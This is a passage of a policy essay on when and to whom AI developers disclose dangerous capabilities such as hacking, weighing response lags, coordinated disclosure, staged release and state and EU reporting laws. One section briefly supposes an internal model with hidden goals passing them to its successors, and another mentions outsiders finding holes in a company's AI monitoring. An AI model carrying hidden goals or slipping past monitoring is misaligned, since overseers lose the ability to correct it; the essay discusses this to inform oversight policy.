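Other leading companies catch up sooner. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. A rival's closed model usually has safeguards, so its arrival does not necessarily make misuse easy. But H can come before any release if someone steals the model or if it does harm during a test, as in the Hugging Face break-in. In those cases, waiting for a product launch would leave no warning time.

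### A worked example

Suppose a model gains a new hacking capability in month 0. The company expects similar models to reach the market around month 6 and open-weight models to match them six months later, so H is month 12. It assumes its disclosure date will not change this timeline, because its rivals are close behind. It also estimates an 80% chance that a public disclosure would make the capability publicly salient immediately.

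The table combines these assumptions with the earlier estimates for orders under existing authority and for new statutes, with linear interpolation between the estimated points. Kokotajlo's range corresponds to disclosure in months 3 to 9.

| Public disclosure | Warning time | Chance of a timely order, if a suitable power exists | Chance of a timely statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12 months | 37% | 4% |
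| Month 3 | 9 months | 35% | 3% |
| Month 6 | 6 months | 32% | 2% |
| Month 9 | 3 months | 16% | under 1% |

Waiting from month 0 to month 6 lowers the chance of a timely order by only about five percentage points, but waiting another three months halves it. The figure in the last row may be too low, because two of the six earlier cases of existing authority had a response within three months. The other figures are also uncertain. At six months, the range given earlier for existing authority would put the chance of a timely order between 20% and 48%.

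Now suppose the company releases the model in month 6 and gives the government access 30 days earlier, as the June 2026 order allows. Officials get the model seven months before H but only one month before the public does. The lag estimates do not apply to that month, because they start at public salience. It is shorter than the two months before the export-control order and the four before Italy's. Thirty days could be enough to test a model and brief an official who already has the power to act, but not to find out which agency has that power.

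The company can also work backwards to find the latest useful disclosure date, which is H minus the lag it wants to allow for. A new statute has about a 30% chance of applying within five years of salience, so getting even that chance would require disclosure 48 months before the capability existed. Before it has the capability, the company can still publish a forecast of what its models will soon be able to do.

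### What passes during a lag

Technology keeps changing while institutions respond. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. If that continued, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

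| Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 1 month, the government's early access | 1.2 times |
| 4 months, the median lag for existing authority | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 24 months | 102 times |

The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A hundredfold increase would raise that to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A statute that first applied two years after a disclosure would therefore cover models very different from the one that prompted it.

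The measured trend is fairly stable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in either direction would put two-year growth between 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at this pace would shift the date of reaching a given task length by about four months.

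It is more doubtful whether these benchmarks predict ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. This gap is a good reason to push H back for a capability that depends on messy, open-ended work. The gap matters less for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

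Capabilities may also be advancing faster than public models suggest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's report as finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. The acceleration was much clearer when unreleased models were included. A company can see those models when it estimates H, but a legislature usually can't.

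### If H is wrong by a year

A one-year error in H matters much more in one direction than the other. The table repeats the example with H in month 0, 12 or 24.

| When others have the capability | Order, disclosure in month 0 | Statute, disclosure in month 0 | Order, disclosure in month 6 | Statute, disclosure in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year earlier than expected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
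| As expected | 37% | 4% | 32% | 2% |
| A year later than expected | 48% | 8% | 43% | 6% |

With immediate disclosure, an earlier H than expected lowers the chance of an order by 37 percentage points, while a later one raises it by only 11. If the company thinks the three dates equally likely, it should average the results, which gives 28% instead of the 37% for the middle date. Planning around the single most likely date would make it overconfident.

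Errors of this kind are easy to make. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, up from about five, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original prediction. METR had switched to newer, harder tasks by then, so this isn't a clean test, but someone who had sharply revised H in March might have overreacted. The March estimate also had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

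### The case for waiting

The calculation so far has assumed that a timely response is good. In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes that governments should hurry to keep up. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. The right to wait is valuable to a company that can invest now or later, because it may learn that the investment is a bad one. Regulators have the same kind of right, and they give it up when they regulate.

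Suppose a capability has a 30% chance of doing harm worth 100, and a rule costing 40 would prevent it. Regulating now prevents an expected harm of 30 at a cost of 40, for a net loss of 10. If the government waits until it knows whether the danger is real, it imposes the rule only if it is, and the expected gain is 0.3 × (100 − 40), or 18.

Rinehart adds that consumer protection, product recalls and court rulings already apply to AI, so waiting does not leave it ungoverned. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a similar case for relying on general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and negligence. Dickinson finds that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have repeatedly marveled at a technology, then feared it, then legislated. Laws made this way can lock in early designs and discourage experiments. They can also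 protect the largest companies, which have the most influence over the drafting. The rules then become hard to update.

The fate of the Communications Decency Act supports this view. So does an example from *Radical Optionality* (2026) by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who favour preparing for AI regulation. Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. However, rules can be easier to change than Dickinson suggests if they include a procedure for amendments, as the recombinant DNA guidelines eventually did.

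General law is also limited when the danger is serious. A court can order compensation after an attack, but the attacker may be anonymous or abroad, and a developer may be unable to pay for all the damage.

### Why waiting needs preparation

In the invented example, the option to wait is worth 18 only if the rule takes effect as soon as the government learns of the danger. If half the harm occurs during the response lag, the expected gain falls to 0.3 × (50 − 40), or 3. If 60% of the harm does, waiting gains nothing. Whether waiting is better than regulating immediately also depends on how likely the danger is. At a 60% chance of danger, regulating immediately would be worth 20, while waiting would be worth only 6 with half the benefit lost to the lag.

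Preparation can preserve some of the value of waiting. Suppose spending 5 in advance shortens the lag so that only a tenth of the harm happens before institutions respond. At the original 30% chance, the expected gain is 0.3 × (90 − 40) − 5, or 10, compared with 3 without preparation. Winter and Bullock make a similar argument. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but hire experts, set up secure testing and collect information, all of which take years and are useful whatever rules follow. They estimate that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

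This preparation can be slow. Germany signed an international statement supporting AI safety institutes in 2024, but its National Security Council did not decide to create one until 8 June 2026, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Officials could have issued an order under existing authority well within that time, but they would have had no such institute to advise them.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks that governments may lose all ability to restrain AI if they wait. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways this could happen and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued improvements in training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

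The proposed restraint is a limit on the computing power used in training. Barnett cites estimates suggesting that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over a two-year lag it would fall by a factor of 9 to 3,600, so a limit that was strict when lawmakers chose it could be far too loose by the time it took effect.

A dangerous model is also much harder to contain than to prevent. Training may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few chips can run the finished model, and no one has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. If Barnett is right, disclosure after training may be too late for the strongest kind of restraint. The deadline would then be the last date governments could still act, which could be long before H.

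The argument depends on how dangerous the model is. Software makers can fix the flaws that a hacking model finds, but nobody has a comparable fix for a system that can build more dangerous successors. Barnett concedes that no one can identify the point of no return in advance and therefore advises governments to act early. That advice is hard to test because someone could repeat it every year without being proved wrong. But Barnett's immediate proposals, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report capabilities, would not halt development. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", which is a reason to support such reports.

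### What to prepare when no statute can arrive in time

With a year or less of warning, a developer should assume that no new statute will apply by H. The most useful legal preparation is to find out which agency has a suitable power and what an order would do in practice. If engineers had reviewed a draft of the Fable order, it might have cut off only foreigners and not Americans as well. Officials can also give an emergency rule an end date, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did with its first trading halts in 2010. That would reduce the risk that a hurried rule becomes permanent, which worries Dickinson.

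Legal definitions of which models a law covers also need care, because they can quickly go out of date. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could update such a threshold much faster than a legislature could.

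A company can make some decisions before it has the capability. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules, which apply only once a specified event occurs. For example, a company might commit that if a model passes a certain hacking test, it will withhold the model until outside testers have checked the safeguards. AI Futures Project similarly proposes that a company start publishing its best internal scores once its models reach a stated level. Managers would then have less room to delay when secrecy became most valuable. The company also needs tests that officials can repeat, with secure computers and cleared staff ready to run them. Otherwise, arranging access could take up much of a 30-day review.

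The people who must fix the flaws also need warning. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A developer planning to disclose a hacking capability should therefore agree with software maintainers beforehand on which flaws to fix first and how to get the updates to users before attackers can study them.

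## Whom to tell, and in what order

A developer with a new hacking capability might warn software maintainers weeks before it tells the public. "Disclosure" can mean any of four acts, which reach different people and begin different response periods.

| Act | Who learns of the capability | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to government | Officials, usually in confidence | The time an agency needs to use a power it already has |
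| Warning defenders | People who can reduce the harm, such as software maintainers | The time they need to build and distribute protections |
| Telling the public | Everyone, including legislators, rivals and attackers | The recognition, rule and capacity lags, once the public notices |
| Releasing the model | Anyone who can use it | The time until someone misuses or copies it |

The response lag starts when a technology becomes publicly salient, not when officials receive a confidential report. If a company briefs a government in January and the public in September, the lag starts in September, and the eight months before that matter only if officials used them. A company can also announce a model without releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

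### Reporting through a clearinghouse

Computer security has a long-standing practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and publishes only after the maker has had time to repair it. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, extend this to AI capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders. They refined the plan through interviews with 66 experts. It has five steps:

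1. A finder identifies the capability. This is usually the developer, but it may be a hired tester, a government evaluator or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally a new office in the US government with secure channels and legal protection for people who report.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends it to the agency that leads on that kind of risk.
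4. The lead agency checks the evidence and works with other agencies, companies and outside experts. If hundreds of lives or more could be at risk, the president and the National Security Council take charge.
5. These defenders act before the capability becomes widely known, for example by repairing software or helping the developer guard the model against theft.

In one hypothetical example, a company finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure without human help. The coordinator alerts CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which confirms the finding. The developer tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with almost no effect.

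Anthropic did much of this with Mythos 22 months after the plan appeared, though without a coordinator. The example gives defenders a year, which now looks generous. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by six or seven months, so real defenders might have only that long.

The coordinating office would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate about $8 million a year for 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. The agencies' own response would cost extra, probably far more than the office itself.

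False alarms could overwhelm such a small office. A company that fears punishment for missing a danger may report everything, and officials who receive many trivial warnings may overlook a serious one. Agreed thresholds would help if they were specific, since one reader might take a "high" risk to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. But a capability that improves slightly every month may never cross a threshold based on sudden jumps, so several of the experts also wanted continuous monitoring.

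Companies may keep quiet because they worry that officials will leak trade secrets and because some tests are legally risky. For example, someone who prompts a model to see whether it can work out nuclear secrets might commit a crime if it can.

A more basic objection is that officials who learn of a danger in private may do nothing about it. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project expects companies to brief the White House on their most powerful systems partly to protect themselves. A president who already knows about a secret project, and has agreed to help protect it, may see a later whistleblower as a traitor. The Mythos case gives this worry slight support. Government organisations tested the model before it was announced, but Anthropic says its work with the government on a new policy came about two weeks after the announcement. However, the testers had only a few weeks, and making policy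 was not their job.

A company can limit the harm from official inaction by setting a publication date when it files its private report. Officials who wanted more time would have to ask for it.

Congress has not created the coordinator. The plan built on the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked. The clearinghouse in Trump's June 2026 order handles software flaws, a narrower job than receiving reports on every dangerous capability.

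### Notice before training

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training. They also promised to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what a company could share before a large training run:

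- the expected dates and the amount of computing power
- the kinds of training data, including any biological sequences
- the capability level it expects, and whether the model might approach a risk threshold
- how it will monitor the model during training
- where the data centre is, who owns it and how the company protects it
- who will test the model, and how much time they will have

Officials could check these items against one another, because computing power, data and training time together give a rough prediction of capability. If a company forecast a modestly capable model from an enormous training run, officials would have reason to ask why.

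Early notice mainly gives other people time to prepare. A testing institute could keep staff free for the month when training ends, and a cybersecurity agency could help protect the data centre. Belfield thinks the burden on companies would be small because they already have all this information.

Rivals could use some of this information, though, to guess release dates from training dates and costs from computing power. Belfield proposes publishing less and giving the rest to governments. For example, a company could state publicly that its security meets its commitments but tell only the government which security standard it has reached.

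Early notice can also miss the capability that turns out to matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Mythos's hacking skill did not come from specialised training, and that hacking was one of many areas in which the model surpassed its predecessors. So Anthropic could have given honest notice of a stronger model without knowing that hacking would be the main concern. Such general notice is more useful for reserving testers than for drafting a rule.

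### Telling the public about internal models

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal scores and also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models their staff are using. Companies would also publish a safety case and let employees criticise it openly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a company's systems are acceptably safe. The model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would stay secret.

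The argument for openness is that without it, a few dozen people would decide whether a very powerful system was trustworthy, under commercial pressure and with little outside criticism. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. That range is a guess, but outside reviewers do find things that companies miss. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic arranged that review with one organisation, so it is better evidence for outside access than for publication.

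Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because it might make rivals speed up, but he now thinks they are already going almost as fast as they can. Secrecy may also fail to keep information from the people it is meant to keep out. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, but Soviet spies still found out about it.

The comparison works for governments with good spies, but less well for criminals and small companies, who might only learn of a capability from an announcement. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would find out sooner. But a benchmark score reveals much less than a training method, and readers of METR's October report could learn its main conclusions despite Anthropic's redactions. A company can therefore tell the public what a model can do without disclosing how it trained the model.

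### Holding a model back

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. By then two recent computer science graduates had built and published their own version, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

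OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody can tell from this whether the delay gave people time to prepare or the model was never very dangerous. The graduates' copy came six months after the announcement, so OpenAI could not have controlled access for much longer.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Such suspicion is reasonable in general, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power. If the danger doesn't appear, people may take the next warning less seriously.

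Mythos was a better case for holding back than GPT-2 because outsiders could check the central claim. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The organisations that maintain such software can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. OpenAI's fear that people would misuse GPT-2 was a prediction about behaviour, which nobody could test in advance.

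Anthropic gave dozens of organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business, access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Almost all the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model, so a general release would have let attackers and maintainers start work on them at the same time. The model drew public attention even without a general release, and within days of the announcement senior federal financial officials had called in the heads of major banks to discuss it.

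Americans for Responsible Innovation praise the decision but object that it was voluntary, because the next company might choose differently. As a possible example, they cite OpenAI, which rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "high" for cybersecurity risk and then allegedly released it without certain safeguards that critics thought the rating required.

Under limited access, the developer also decides who counts as a defender. A large software company is an obvious choice, while a small firm or a foreign hospital may have to wait for others to fix the programs it uses.

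Anthropic says transparency alone is no longer enough. It wants governments to have the legal power to block dangerous releases and a permanent function to track hacking capabilities. The company has an interest in how such rules are written, but the power to block releases would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals.

### The case against delaying release

Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, thinks delaying a release can make people less safe. In AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland recommends that a company delay public release only if it also slows its development and internal use of the model.

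Staff at AI companies use the latest model to help with research on its successor. If that model has hidden goals, it may pass them on, and once it does most of the research it will be hard to correct. A check before public release comes too late to prevent this. Meanwhile, everyone outside the company is using an older model and may underestimate how fast the technology is moving, so a longer gap between internal use and public release can delay public salience without delaying the danger.

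Misuse is the obvious objection to releasing a model early. Lifland concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because defenders also learn from wide use what they face, and a sudden jump in public capability could catch them unprepared. Rivals could also use a released model for their own research or train their models on its answers, which Lifland thinks may be the biggest downside of releasing early.

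Roughly four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, Lifland wrote that he tentatively believed it would have been best to release the model soon after training. That is hard to accept for a model that had found flaws that were mostly still unfixed. The argument is much stronger for a model whose main danger lies in what it does inside the company, since keeping it from the public doesn't reduce that danger.

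A company can also close part of the gap by publishing what its internal models can do without releasing them, as Kokotajlo proposes. Lifland expects that giving outsiders limited access would miss most of the benefits of release, because people understand a model best by using it. That may be true for researchers and businesses, but the announcement of Mythos alone got officials working within about two weeks, so the response lag can start without a release.

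### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover disclosure by the largest developers: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which applies from January 2027; and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting their binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

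| Subject | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Public report by the day of release | Public report by the day of release | Full report to the AI Office by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if the office accepts an interim report |
| Internal use | Confidential summary of any risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule | An account, in the report on each model, of how the company uses it in development |
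| Incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient of confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, for some incidents, national authorities |

None of these rules requires a company to report a dangerous capability when it first finds one. In California and New York, the duty to publish depends on "deploying" a model, which both laws define as making it available to a third party, excluding access for testing. In both states, most incidents count only if someone dies or is injured, or if the damage is catastrophic, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July might not qualify. The EU code is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity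 breach.

The two states cover internal use, but a three-month reporting cycle is slow. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos only 42 days before its public announcement, so that whole period could fall between two summaries. At the current rate of progress measured by METR, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 80% in three months.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies other weaknesses. Both state laws require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Officials receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently, whereas nuclear power stations have government inspectors on site. In the EU, the limits of the AI Act's research exemption are unclear because the Act also treats a company's "own use" of a system as putting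 it into service. A company that uses a model to do research could argue that it is exempt.

The office that receives information may also fail to pass it on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state may share incident reports with the federal government, among others. That provision also covers whistleblower reports but does not mention the summaries on internal use. New York's regulator may share both incident reports and summaries with other agencies. It can also consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able to close some gaps without a new statute. Amendments dated 27 March 2026 set these terms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

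The EU goes furthest in asking about models that do not exist yet. Companies that sign the code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and describe how they plan to develop each model over the following six months. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an early draft would have required notice two weeks before training began. Under the final rules in the AI Act, a company instead has up to two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the Act's threshold for computing power, or after the company learns that it will.

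All three systems use computing power to decide which models to cover. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A capable model can stay below that threshold if its developer trains it efficiently. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would lower the threshold to 10^25.

### Regular reports on internal models

A proposal from April 2026 would give these internal reports more content. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, focus on models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or writing training data, even if customers can use the same models. They list questions about capabilities, uses, safeguards and internal governance, and pick out four as the most valuable for the least burden:

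1. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it finds some?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The second question matters most for the response lag because its answer would show directly how far behind the public is. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. They would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Anthropic would probably have had to report on Mythos in late February, about six weeks before it told the public.

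Publishing some of the answers could make matters worse. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore keep such figures confidential where a summary could set off a race. A company might also avoid looking for problems if it had to publish them.

They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published claim can later embarrass them. This seems optimistic as long as outsiders cannot check most of the claims. They do acknowledge the verification problem and cite a promising example, a METR risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the strongest models they had in-house.

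### Choosing an order

The right order depends on who can reduce the harm. Software maintainers can fix the flaws that a hacking model finds, so they should be told early. Biological findings should go to government first, because nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in a few weeks and the details could help an attacker. If the danger comes from a company's own use of a model, the company is a poor judge of it, so outsiders need to know quickly.

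How long the private stage can last depends on the warning time, because a delay in telling the public does more harm when time is short. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, suppose a company spends two months working privately with defenders before it tells the public. If others will have the capability in twelve months, the delay lowers the chance of a timely order under existing authority only from 37% to 36%. If they will have it in three months, the chance falls from 16% to 5%.

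The table applies this reasoning to four kinds of capability. Its recommendations are judgements, and a company should write down its own recommendations before it needs them. In every case, the public announcement should describe the danger without explaining how to cause it.

| Capability | Less than 3 months of warning | 3 months or more | Signs that the choice is going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
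| Hacking | Tell government and maintainers on the same day and the public within a week. Limit access to defenders. | Give maintainers and government one or two months, with a fixed date for telling the public. Release after the most urgent fixes reach users. | Users are not installing fixes, attackers are exploiting the same flaws, or defenders outside the chosen group cannot get help. |
| Help with biological weapons | Tell government at once and the public within two weeks. Block the capability in any released version. | Tell government first, then companies that make DNA to order. Release only after outside testers have failed to get round the safeguards. | No agency has taken charge after two weeks, or testers keep finding ways round the safeguards. |
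| Automating AI research | Tell government and the public together. Limit internal use until outsiders have examined the model. | Publish internal scores every 90 days and give evaluators access. Do not delay release while internal use keeps growing. | The gap between internal and public models widens with each report, or staff go to outsiders because managers ignore them. |
| Mass persuasion or fraud | Tell the public at once, since they are the targets, and warn banks and online platforms. | Release in stages and measure misuse at each one. | Others have copied the model while the company still withholds it, or repeated warnings have come to nothing and people have stopped listening. |
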